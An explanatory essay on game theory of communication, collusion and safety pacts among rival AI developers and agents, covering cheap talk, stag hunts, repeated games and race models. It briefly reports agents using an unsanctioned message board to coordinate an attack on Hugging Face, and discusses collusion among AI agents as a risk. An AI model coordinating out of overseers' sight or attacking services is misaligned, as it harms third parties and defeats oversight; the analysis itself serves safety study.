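# Collusion and information sharing among competing AI agents and developers: when open messaging helps or hurts safety

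## What rivals can gain and lose by talking

Economists and courts have long studied what happens when competing companies talk to each other. The same question now applies to developers, the companies and state projects that compete to build frontier AI systems (the most capable of their time). Developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The question also applies to agents, which are AI systems, today usually language models, that act over many steps towards a goal someone has given them. Two agents are rivals when they work for rival owners, as when competing shops each run a pricing agent. What rivals agree on also affects outsiders, meaning the buyers, overseers and members of the public who take no part in the conversation.

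A channel is any means rivals can use to exchange messages. It may be private, like a call between two chief executives or a direct link between two agents, or shared by a group, like a message board or an industry body. Public statements can work as channels too. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a case in which container shipping companies signalled coming price rises through public announcements. The European Commission responded by making them stop publishing such non-binding intentions.

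Rivals can share many kinds of information, including their intentions, how advanced their systems are (capability information), warnings of danger, research results and prices. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* summarises a 2014 statement on cybersecurity by American competition authorities. They considered technical details of threats and defences unlikely to cause trouble, but treated prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans as sensitive. The pace of AI development and the timing of releases are not clearly harmless by that standard, and they are the topics that developers worried about a race would most want to discuss.

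By mid-September 2026, OpenAI had been in talks with Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents shared an owner, so they were not rivals.

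### Two developers and one choice

Suppose two developers, A and B, are each about to release a system. Each can either be careful, testing thoroughly and accepting a delay, or rush. The numbers below represent how good each outcome is overall for the developer itself, with A's number first.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A rushes** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

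If B is careful, A gets 4 from being careful and 5 from rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 from being careful and 2 from rushing. Rushing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both rush and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each by being careful. Both rushing is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Both being careful is not, because either side could go from 4 to 5 by rushing. Game theorists call a game with this ordering of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which the police offer each of two suspects leniency for informing on the other.

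The game changes if a developer that rushes alone takes all the blame when its system fails, so that it gets 3 instead of 5 while the other payoffs stay the same. Rushing is still the better response to a rival that rushes (2 against 0), but being careful is now the better response to a careful rival (4 against 3). The game has two equilibria in which each side makes a definite choice, "both careful" and "both rush", and the developers could end up in either. This is a stag hunt, named for two hunters who can bring down a stag together but can each leave to catch a hare alone. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) explains that players defect in a stag hunt because they fear the other side won't cooperate, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they defect out of both fear and greed.

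Reassurance alone can be enough to make care the better choice in the stag hunt, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. In the stag hunt, care is worth 4*p* to A and rushing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so care is better once *p* exceeds two thirds. A developer that thinks its rival equally likely to be careful or to rush will therefore rush, while one that is 80 percent sure its rival will be careful will be careful too. In the prisoner's dilemma, rushing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is larger than 4*p* at every value of *p*, so A does better by rushing even if it is certain that B will be careful. Changing that requires different payoffs, or future dealings in which A would be worse off for having rushed now.

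Cooperation in the stag hunt is harder with more rivals. Suppose that the payoffs are the same as before, but A benefits from being careful only if every other developer is careful too, and that A thinks each rival has an independent 85 percent chance of being careful. With one rival, that is more than enough for A to be careful. With three, the chance that all of them are careful is about 61 percent, so A rushes.

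### Which game is the real one?

Writers on AI races disagree about this. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theoretic scenarios for testing language models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma picture that advocates of racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) rely on. It argues that racing adds to several risks, that its advantages may be smaller than they look, and that it makes the opponent more likely to race. On this view, the table's rewards for rushing are too high, and lowering the 5 far enough would remove the dilemma.

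Rivals may also prefer that both of them rush. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player gets 2 in a round when both are unsafe and only 1 when both are safe. A lone unsafe player gets 2.4 and its safe opponent 0.6. Taken round by round, these payoffs give the players no reason to want a safety pact. The dilemma comes from a private risk that builds up for unsafe players. Two players who stay safe throughout expect 59 points each over the whole race, and two who are unsafe throughout expect 68 × (1 − *r*) each, where *r* is the maximum level of that risk. The two totals are equal when *r* is about 13 percent. Below that, both players do better if both rush. Above it, both would gain from a safety pact, though each would still be tempted to break it.

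The designers chose those payoffs, and nobody has measured those of actual developers. But the 13 percent shows how much depends on the danger developers themselves expect to bear. *r* excludes harm that falls entirely on outsiders, so two rivals may have nothing to discuss even when the public has a lot at stake.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) compare the expected value of care and of rushing, as above, without assuming a particular game. They find five factors that favour care, shown here with the matching values from the table: more trust that the other side will be careful (a higher *p*), a larger gain from mutual care (the 4), a smaller loss for a developer who is careful while the other rushes (the 0), a smaller reward for rushing while the other is careful (the 5) and a worse result when everyone rushes (the 2).

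This suggests roughly how different messages affect cooperation. A statement of intentions affects trust if the other side believes it. A warning that a technique is dangerous lowers the payoff its reader expects from rushing. A shared safety method can make it easier to be careful, and so raise the payoff of 4. Sharing information about capabilities is more likely to cause problems, because Askell and colleagues expect closely matched developers to find cooperation harder. News that the race is close could therefore undo the effect of the reassurances.

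### The same numbers, with prices

The same payoffs apply if A and B are sellers, "careful" means "keep the price high" and "rush" means "cut the price". If both keep the price high, they get 4 each. If one undercuts the other, it takes the customers and gets 5, while the other gets 0. If both cut the price, they get 2 each. But the effect on everyone else is nearly the opposite of before, because buyers lose when both sellers keep the price high.

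| What the rivals do | Their payoffs | Outsiders, if the choice is about testing | Outsiders, if the choice is about price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 4, 4 | Well-tested systems | High prices from both |
| One breaks ranks | 5, 0 | One poorly tested system | One cheap seller |
| Both break ranks | 2, 2 | Two poorly tested systems | Low prices from both |

Askell and colleagues use the example of a price war, which is a collective action problem for companies but mostly good for consumers. Competition law exists partly to stop companies from solving that problem.

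*Collusion* here means coordination between rivals that benefits them at the expense of outsiders. *Safety coordination* means coordination between rivals that lowers a risk of harm to outsiders, such as joint testing or a joint slowdown. Some definitions of collusion are narrower. Idowu and colleagues describe it as a coordinated departure from rules or norms to gain an advantage over others, and many accounts require secrecy. The classic cartel meets both conditions, but the definition here omits them because buyers pay the same high price whether or not the sellers hide their agreement, and the rules may not yet cover AI agents.

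The two definitions differ only in what happens to outsiders, so the rivals' payoffs cannot be used to tell which one applies. If a channel raises the payoffs of A and B from 2 each to 4 each, it has helped A and B, but whether it has helped anyone else depends on what they discussed. Likewise, when agents in an experiment "cooperate more" because they can exchange messages, readers can judge whether the result is good or bad for safety only if they know who bears the consequences.

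Rivals can also reach the high price through *tacit collusion*, in which they exchange no messages but watch and respond to each other's actions. Suppose the sellers compete every week and each keeps its price high until the other cuts, after which it cuts too, permanently. A seller that undercuts gains 1 this week (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later week (2 instead of 4). If there is no known last week, holding the price is worthwhile as long as next week counts for at least a third as much as this week. Closing the messaging channel removes none of the conditions under which, according to Idowu and colleagues, such arrangements tend to last: few rivals, who meet repeatedly and can see each other's behaviour, a credible punishment for cheating, and barriers that keep newcomers out.

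Repetition can support careful testing by the same logic, and Askell and colleagues expect repeated dilemmas to be easier to solve than single encounters. But a rival's prices are usually visible, while the quality of its internal testing usually isn't. They note that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement to develop AI responsibly, and developers can't respond to a breach they can't see. Silence between rivals may therefore prevent less price-fixing and more safety coordination than one would hope.

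When safety coordination fails, rivals can enter a *race to the bottom*, in which each cuts safety because it expects the others to. In Askell and colleagues' account, one company moves money and time from safety to speed, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then have a reason to follow. They may all end up in much the same positions as before, but with riskier systems, and winning may barely be worth it. The argument assumes that coming first is worth something, which they concede may be false, since late entrants often learn from the leader's mistakes. Their most plausible explanation for why drug companies, which also care about speed, don't race to the bottom in this way is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make companies in established industries pay for more of the harm they cause.

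### When one pact fits both descriptions

A joint slowdown is harder to classify than either of the examples above. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers an antitrust suit alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming their paying subscribers. In a related complaint, the head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He objected to who writes the guardrails for AI and whose interests they protect, without denying that guardrails are needed.

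An allegation in a lawsuit and a competitor's complaint are weak evidence of what the companies agreed, or whether they agreed on anything, but they do show that outsiders have different interests. A subscriber may lose a better product this year but gain protection from an accident, while a smaller developer may just face higher entry requirements. These losses are less of a problem when a pact only commits companies to common tests because, as Askell and colleagues stress, companies can cooperate on safety while still competing in research. A slowdown restrains the research competition itself. It can still be safety coordination, but someone has to show that it really reduces risk, and by enough to justify what outsiders give up.

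### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to act together. In *conflict*, agents with different but overlapping goals miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. *Collusion* is cooperation that people did not want.

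In one example of miscoordination, one driving model was trained to pull over to the right for an ambulance and another to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training. Talking is most useful in cases like this because no agent has a reason to lie. One can announce what it will do, and the others can adjust. A race to the bottom counts as conflict, and a price pact counts as collusion. The stag hunt falls somewhere between miscoordination and conflict, because both sides prefer the same outcome but each would be worse off if it cooperated and the other didn't.

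This scheme can be used only after deciding whether cooperation is desirable, and the agents' goals do not determine that. Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of separating beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion the boundary problem, and they consider it unsolved. It may persist even as agents become more capable. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, but they warn that conflict and collusion could get worse because those problems come from the agents' goals.

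## How messages that bind nobody change what rivals do

A developer can tell a rival that it will spend three more months testing its next model, then release the model a week later. Unless the two have a contract or some way to check, the message doesn't commit the sender to anything. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*. In *Signaling Games*, Sobel (2007) defines cheap talk as messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff, so they matter only through what the listener does next.

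Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that cheap talk can be useful but doesn't always lead rivals to the best outcome available. If a lie would hurt the speaker as well as the listener who believes it, the speaker has a reason to tell the truth. What talk can achieve therefore depends on how far the two sides' interests coincide.

### Information from a biased source

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models communication between two sides whose interests only partly coincide. One side knows something and sends a message about it, and the other side then acts. Suppose developer A has tested a technique that its rival B might also use, and knows its danger, θ, on a scale from 0 to 1. B knows only that every value is equally likely. B wants its level of caution to match θ. A benefits from a slower rival, so it wants B to choose a slightly higher level,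 θ + *b*, where *b* measures A's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between B's caution and the level that side wants.

A can't credibly report the exact number. If B believed A's reports, A would add *b* to the truth. If B expected this and subtracted *b*, A would add 2*b*, and so on. But A can credibly say something vaguer. Suppose *b* is 0.1, and A says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. B responds to "low" by choosing 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and to "high" by choosing 0.65, the middle of the upper range. If the true danger is 0.2, A would like B to choose 0.3. A's only way to exaggerate is to say "high", which would put B 0.35 above that. Saying "low" leaves B only 0.15 below it, so A tells the truth.

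The cutoff of 0.3 follows from the bias. When the danger is exactly at the cutoff *c*, A must be indifferent between the two words, so A's preferred level, *c* + *b*, must be halfway between B's two responses, *c*/2 and (1 + *c*)/2. That gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the cutoff falls to zero, and A would say "high" whatever it had found.

A smaller bias allows more words. The same calculation for many words, in Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), shows that each range must be 4*b* longer than the one before it. *N* ranges therefore fit between 0 and 1 only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1, which allows seven words at a bias of 0.01, three at 0.05 and two at 0.1. Crawford and Sobel proved that communication takes this form for a much wider class of preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in part of the original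 proof, leaving the theorem intact.

With a bias of 0.1, the two words remove about 63 percent of B's expected squared error and lower A's expected loss by the same amount. Exact reports would lower both losses further, so the vagueness hurts A too. Before running its test, A would commit to reporting the result exactly if it could, but cheap talk gives it no way to do so.

There is always another equilibrium, in which nobody learns anything. If B ignores every message, A may as well choose its words at random, which gives B good reason to ignore them. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, and it exists even when the two sides want exactly the same thing. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd in that case, because people who share a language start from what the words usually mean and then ask why the speaker would want them believed. On this view, a listener may disbelieve a message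 but won't treat it as noise for no reason.

### When a promise is worth believing

Developers also talk about what they intend to do. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to such messages. A message is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I'll be in the restaurant on the corner", said to a friend the speaker hopes to eat with, passes both tests.

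In the stag hunt above, a developer that rushes alone gets 3 instead of 5. Suppose A promises to be careful. If B believes this, B will be careful too, and A will then do better by keeping its word (4) than by rushing (3), so the promise is self-committing. Such a promise seems to be enough, since the developers' only problem was that each had to be more than two thirds sure the other would be careful.

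Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, objected that the promise proves little. A developer that intends to rush would make the same promise, because it gets 3 if its rival is careful and only 2 if its rival rushes. The promise therefore isn't self-signalling, since A would make it whether or not it meant to keep it.

The damage depends on how many of those who intend to rush would make the promise. Suppose B starts out thinking that A is equally likely to be careful or to rush, that a careful A always promises, and that an A that means to rush promises with probability *m*. After hearing the promise, B should put the chance that A will be careful at 1/(1 + *m*). If *m* is 1, as Aumann assumes, that chance is still one half, and B rushes. But B would be careful too if the chance were above two thirds. That requires *m* to be below one half, meaning that an A that intends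 to rush would make the false promise less than half the time.

This calculation assumes that A has decided what to do before it speaks. Farrell had argued in 1988 that the order matters. He found Aumann's objection compelling when a player chooses its action before its message. But if the player speaks before deciding, its promise can change what it does, because expecting to be believed gives it a reason to be careful. Farrell and Rabin later acknowledged the force of the objection but still suspected that talk would do a good deal to bring about the better outcome.

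### What people did when they could promise

Two sets of experiments tested the disagreement. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had students in Manchester play stag hunts over computers, with a different opponent in each of ten rounds. In some sessions, both players first simultaneously announced their intended choices. In Game I, a player choosing the safe option got 800 points whatever the other did, so they had no reason to mislead the other player. In Game II, the safe option paid 900 if the other player cooperated and 700 if not, so Aumann's objection applies.

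In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) had students in Barcelona play games with three payoff tables to which the objection applies. Only one player in each pair sent a message, by marking a paper form. In the main version, the sender marked the form and then chose an action. In another version, which used only one of the tables, the sender chose the action before marking the form.

| Experiment | Does Aumann's objection apply? | Better equilibrium reached without messages | Better equilibrium reached with messages |
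|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester, Game I | No | 2% | 70% |
| Manchester, Game II | Yes | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Barcelona, message then action | Yes | 16% | 86% |
| Barcelona, action then message | Yes | 13% | 38% |

The Manchester results seem to support Aumann. Players announced cooperation about equally often in both games, but when both players announced it, they reached the better equilibrium in 137 of 148 cases in Game I and only 32 of 130 in Game II. In Barcelona, however, 94 percent of senders who announced cooperation then cooperated.

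The payoffs don't explain the gap, because pairs still reached the better equilibrium 84 percent of the time when Charness repeated his procedure with the Game II payoffs. He suggests that simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret, that a handwritten mark may be more credible than a keystroke, and that the two groups of students may have expected different things of each other. He doesn't claim to know which explanation is right.

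I think the last of these deserves more attention than it usually gets.

In Game II, cooperating made sense only if a player was at least seven-eighths sure that the other would cooperate. Players who had agreed to cooperate did so only about half the time, so sceptics in Manchester were right to doubt them. In Barcelona, the required confidence ranged from two-thirds to seven-eighths, and listeners who trusted a promise were right to do so. Each group's expectations were accurate for that group, so whether the same promise is worth believing can depend on the community of players.

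Messages also raised cooperation in Game II, so neither experiment supports the strongest version of Aumann's claim, that talk has no effect. The order of message and choice did matter, as Farrell had expected. When Barcelona senders had already chosen, 82 percent still announced cooperation, but only 57 percent of those had cooperated. Results also varied widely between groups, and they did not differ significantly from play without messages under the most cautious statistical test. A developer that has already fixed its release date when it talks to a rival is closer to this version than to the one in which senders sent messages before choosing.

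Giving players a reason to be honest doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In a third Manchester game, players who chose the safe option preferred that their opponents choose it too. Players kept 18 of 25 agreements to cooperate, but they announced cooperation less than half the time, and many used the messages to settle on the worse equilibrium. That equilibrium earned them 900 points instead of 1,000, and the extra 100 points may not have seemed worth the risk.

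Rivals may also both want a pact but disagree about which one. Two developers might each prefer a common set of safety tests to separate ones, but each want the common set to be its own. Farrell and Rabin point out that if both announce their favourite at once, the messages cancel out, whereas a single speaker can settle the matter. In a plain stag hunt, messages from both players can work better than a message from one. Charness reports an experiment by Cooper and colleagues (1992) in which pairs reached the better equilibrium 53 percent of the time when one player could send a message and 90 percent when both could.

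### Promises in a prisoner's dilemma

If a developer that rushes alone gets 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and the promise fails both tests. A wants B to be careful no matter what A plans to do, and A gains by breaking its promise even if B believes it. If the players care only about these payoffs and play the game once, talking doesn't change what they do.

Charness included a prisoner's dilemma to check that his students weren't just keeping their word out of habit. Senders promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time, but about one in ten of those who promised actually cooperated. Listeners didn't believe the promises and cooperated about as rarely.

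Farrell and Rabin add that people sometimes treat a prisoner's dilemma with moderate stakes as if it were a stag hunt, because they would rather cooperate with someone who cooperates. Talk can then help because the players' real payoffs differ from those in the payoff table. Developers can't count on this when the stakes are billions of dollars.

### Repeating the game

Future rounds can sustain care if each developer answers a breach by rushing permanently, as the two sellers answered a price cut. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be the weight a developer gives to the next round relative to the current one. It reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A developer that stays careful expects 4 + 4δ + 4δ² and so on, which adds up to 4/(1 − δ). One that rushes gets 5 now and 2 in every later round. Care is at least as good if

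4/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 4 ≥ 5 − 3δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 4)/(5 − 2), or 1/3, as for the sellers.

This assumes that the rival sees the breach after one round. If it takes *k* rounds, the cheater collects 5 in each of them before its payoff drops to 2. Its total is then 5(1 − δ^*k*)/(1 − δ) + 2δ^*k*/(1 − δ), and the same multiplication gives 4 ≥ 5 − 3δ^*k*. This requires δ^*k* ≥ 1/3, so the minimum discount factor rises from 1/3 to the *k*th root of 1/3.

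| Rounds before the rival notices | Smallest δ that sustains care |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.91 |

Suppose each round lasts a month, and a developer that is otherwise perfectly patient expects a 10 percent chance each month that the race will end for good, so its discount factor δ is 0.9. It would keep a pact if its rival could detect cheating within six months, but not if detection took a year.

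The problem is worse when both developers know which round is the last. Both would rush in that round, because no later round remains in which rushing could be punished. Since they would rush in the last round regardless, neither could be rewarded there for taking care in the round before, so they would rush in that one too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

Even when δ is high enough, repetition only makes a pact possible. Rushing in every round is still an equilibrium, and developers that are already rushing need a way out. Farrell and Rabin consider the same problem for two sellers, one of which proposes that both cut output to raise the price. The proposal is self-committing if both are patient enough, but it isn't self-signalling, because a seller that plans to cheat also wants its rival to cut output. With the payoffs used here, an insincere proposer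 gets 5 instead of 2 until its rival notices, and is then no worse off than before.

Farrell and Rabin still doubt that such invitations are harmless. They cite experimental evidence that talk about prices helps sellers collude, and note that competition law discourages it. They also point out that the invitation is informative if a cheater ends up worse off than if nobody had proposed a pact. Suppose a caught cheater gets 1 in every later round instead of 2, perhaps because customers or staff leave a company that broke a public pledge. With detection after one round, an insincere proposer expects 5 + δ/(1 − δ), compared with 2/(1 − δ) if it says nothing. If δ is above 3/4, an insincere developer does better by saying nothing, so a rival has good reason to believe a developer that makes the offer.

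### When rivals see each other poorly

Rivals often have only ambiguous evidence of cheating. If a seller's sales fall, a rival may have undercut its price, or demand may have been weak. If a developer releases a model early, it may have skipped a test or finished it quickly.

Suppose both sides see the same evidence after each round. It points to cheating with probability *d* if one of them cheated and with probability *f* if neither did, and whenever it does, the pact ends permanently. While the pact lasts, it is worth 2/(1 − δ(1 − *f*)) more to each side than permanent rushing. Cheating gains 1 now but raises the chance of losing that amount from *f* to *d*. Setting the gain against the expected loss gives the condition

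δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2*d* − 3*f*).

With perfect evidence (*d* = 1 and *f* = 0), the minimum δ is 1/3 again. If the evidence detects 50 percent of cheating and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of rounds, the minimum rises to 0.59. If it detects 90 percent and gives a false alarm in 2 percent of rounds, the minimum is just above 0.36. No pact of this kind can survive if *d* is less than 1.5 times *f*. False alarms also reduce the pact's expected value even if nobody ever cheats. At a δ of 0.9, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent cuts it from 20 to about 10.5.

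Messages can help sellers collude by improving the evidence of cheating, even when the messages can't be verified. *On Communication and Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2016) models sellers that see neither their rivals' prices nor their rivals' sales, but report their own sales to each other. When all of them keep the price high, their sales tend to move together, so honest reports tend to match. A seller that secretly cuts its price weakens that link. It can no longer guess its rivals' sales well, so it doesn't know which lie would match their reports. Mismatched reports set off a price war. The paper identifies conditions under which sellers can come close to monopoly profits this way, while equally patient sellers that exchange no reports cannot.

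*Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) examines detailed notes from the meetings of a real cartel, the Sugar Institute, which American sugar refiners set up as a trade association in the late 1920s. Members standardised their business practices, which made secret discounts easier to spot, but they didn't set prices or output directly. They used the meetings to interpret the rules and adapt them to new circumstances, to explain actions that others might mistake for cheating, and to decide whether someone had cheated. In the terms used above, standard practices raised *d* and explanations lowered *f*. Some refiners did cheat, but the others retaliated only to a limited extent, whereas in the simple theory punishment is permanent and nobody cheats.

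These conditions are the same whether rivals are keeping to an agreed price or an agreed standard of testing. Common definitions, regular reports, meetings to clear up suspicions and a procedure for judging accusations would help a safety pact last for the same reasons they helped the refiners. A rule that bans rivals from using any of these tools would weaken both kinds of pact.

The sales reports in Awaya and Krishna's model are harder to adapt to AI development. They are informative because sellers face related demand, whereas one developer's test results may reveal little about how carefully another has tested, unless both run the same tests on similar systems. Without such a link, a developer that skipped its tests could invent a plausible report.

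When a cartel punishes a cheat, prices fall and buyers gain, but when a developer punishes a rival by rushing, the public faces two poorly tested systems instead of one. A safety pact therefore has more reason to keep its punishments short. With the payoffs used here, one round of mutual rushing followed by a return to care is enough to deter cheating if the rival notices it after one round and δ is at least 1/2, because the cheater gains 1 and then loses 2δ. If cheating goes unnoticed for three rounds, the cheater gains 3 before it loses 2, so one round of punishment won't deter the cheater, however patient it is.

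## Telling rivals how capable one's systems are

Developers also tell each other, directly or through the press, what their systems can do. They publish benchmark results (scores on standard tests), demonstrate models before releasing them and announce release dates. A rival that believes this information learns how far ahead or behind it is, which it would not learn from a promise to be careful. News that the race is close could do harm even when it is true, and two models of technology races show when it does.

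### A race in which safety costs speed

The earlier model comes from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report that *AI & Society* published in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

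The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's system works, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. A team doesn't care who succeeds if *e* is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The maximum μ sets how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat a fully careful rival of any capability by dropping all its precautions, but if μ is 4, it usually can't.

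The model has three versions, which differ in what the teams know when they choose their safety levels:

- With *no information*, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own.
- With *private information*, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'.
- With *public information*, every team knows every capability. "Public" here means known to all the teams, whether or not anyone else knows.

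### A small gap and a large one

Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities, A is ahead of B by 0.1, and enmity is 0.5. If A chose a safety level of 0.4, B could overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.3. B would do so, because winning that way would be worth almost 0.3 to it, whereas letting A win would be worth 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. To stay ahead, A has to cut its safety level to 0.2. B would then have to drop below 0.1 to overtake, which is worth no more than the 0.1 it gets by letting A win. A therefore wins, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

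If the gap is 0.8 instead, A can take every precaution. B could overtake only by cutting its own precautions below 0.2, and it gets 0.5 from A's success, so the chance of disaster is zero.

For a gap of Δ, B wants to overtake whenever *s* − Δ is larger than (1 − *e*)*s*, so A is secure only up to a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity. Raising enmity to 1 makes both races more dangerous, because B then gains nothing from A's success. The chance of disaster becomes 90 percent with the small gap and 20 percent with the large one.

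### Why ignorance came out safest

Before the race, nobody knows what the gap will be, so Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities that the teams might have. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| μ | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
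| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In every row, the safest case is the one in which no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. In the second row, for example, a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. Winning is worth at most 1 more to it than losing, so its expected gain is at most 0.005. But the team already had an even chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of ruining its own success, an expected loss of 0.005. Neither team therefore has a reason to lower its safety.

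A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, while a team that knows it is strong can stay careful because it will probably win anyway. With two teams and private information, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.5 takes only a quarter of the possible precautions, while one with a capability of 2 takes all of them.

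With public information, strength alone no longer makes a team careful. Two very capable teams cut corners if they know they are close.

This difference explains why a wider range of capabilities favours secrecy. With private information, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, which means its rival is weak too. Doubling μ from 2 to 4 halves the chance that any one team is weak, so it cuts the risk to a quarter. With public information, the winner is reckless if the two teams are close, and doubling μ reduces the chance of that by only about half.

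When the range, μ, is narrow and enmity is below 1, public information is safer than private. By the formulas, this holds up to a μ of about 1.67 for an enmity of 0.5 and about 1.44 for an enmity of 0.9. At an enmity of 1, the two are equally risky up to a μ of 1, and public information is riskier above that. So the paper's best-known conclusion, that more information means more danger, always holds only when the comparison is with complete ignorance.

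Complete ignorance is also the least realistic case. Armstrong and colleagues defended it by arguing that people in 2013 knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A developer that constantly tests its own models isn't in that position, so the more useful comparison is between private and public information, where either can be safer.

More teams usually mean more danger. With a μ of 2 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 60 percent with no information, from 33 to 67 percent with private information and from 42 to 67 percent with public information. The exception is private information with a wide range of capabilities. At a μ of 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent with private information, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak. With public information, it still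 raises the risk, from about 10 to 22 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. A newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also supports having fewer firms, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), because when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed.

### When the better system can lose

In the model so far, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. This makes a close race so dangerous, because even a tiny cut in safety can decide it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this rule with one in which luck also affects who wins. The paper is about two states racing for a military technology, but the mathematics applies equally to two companies.

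In their version, a developer's odds of winning are exp(*m* × its lead in score), where *m* is the race's *decisiveness*. If *m* is 0, each side has an even chance whatever its score. If *m* is 5, a lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning, and if *m* is 50, the same lead gives a 99 percent chance. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

Adding luck to the model can lead two exactly matched developers to take precautions, whereas in the original model they take none. If one of them lowers its safety level, *s*, slightly, its chance of winning rises at a rate of *m*/4, where *m* is the decisiveness. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*, where *e* is the enmity. But lowering safety also adds risk in the half of cases in which the developer would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is 2/(*e* × *m*). With an enmity of 1, each developer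 chooses a safety level of 0.4 if the decisiveness is 5, and both are completely safe if it is 2 or less.

Solving the same equations for unequal developers, with public information and an enmity of 1, gives these chances of disaster:

| Decisiveness | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (the 2013 model) | 90% | 20% |
| 5 | 59% | 30% |
| 2 | 2% | 9% |

Luck makes the close race much safer, because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win. It has a mixed effect on the uneven race, because a developer that is far behind and has taken few precautions may now win. At a decisiveness of 5, this risk is large enough to make the uneven race more dangerous than it was in the original model.

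Telling rivals about capabilities therefore has two opposing effects, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Rivals compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn they are close. Lower decisiveness weakens the second effect, but it does less to reduce the risk when capabilities are private. That risk comes from developers that know they are weak but don't know how capable their rivals are. They can't rule out a close race, so they keep taking risks.

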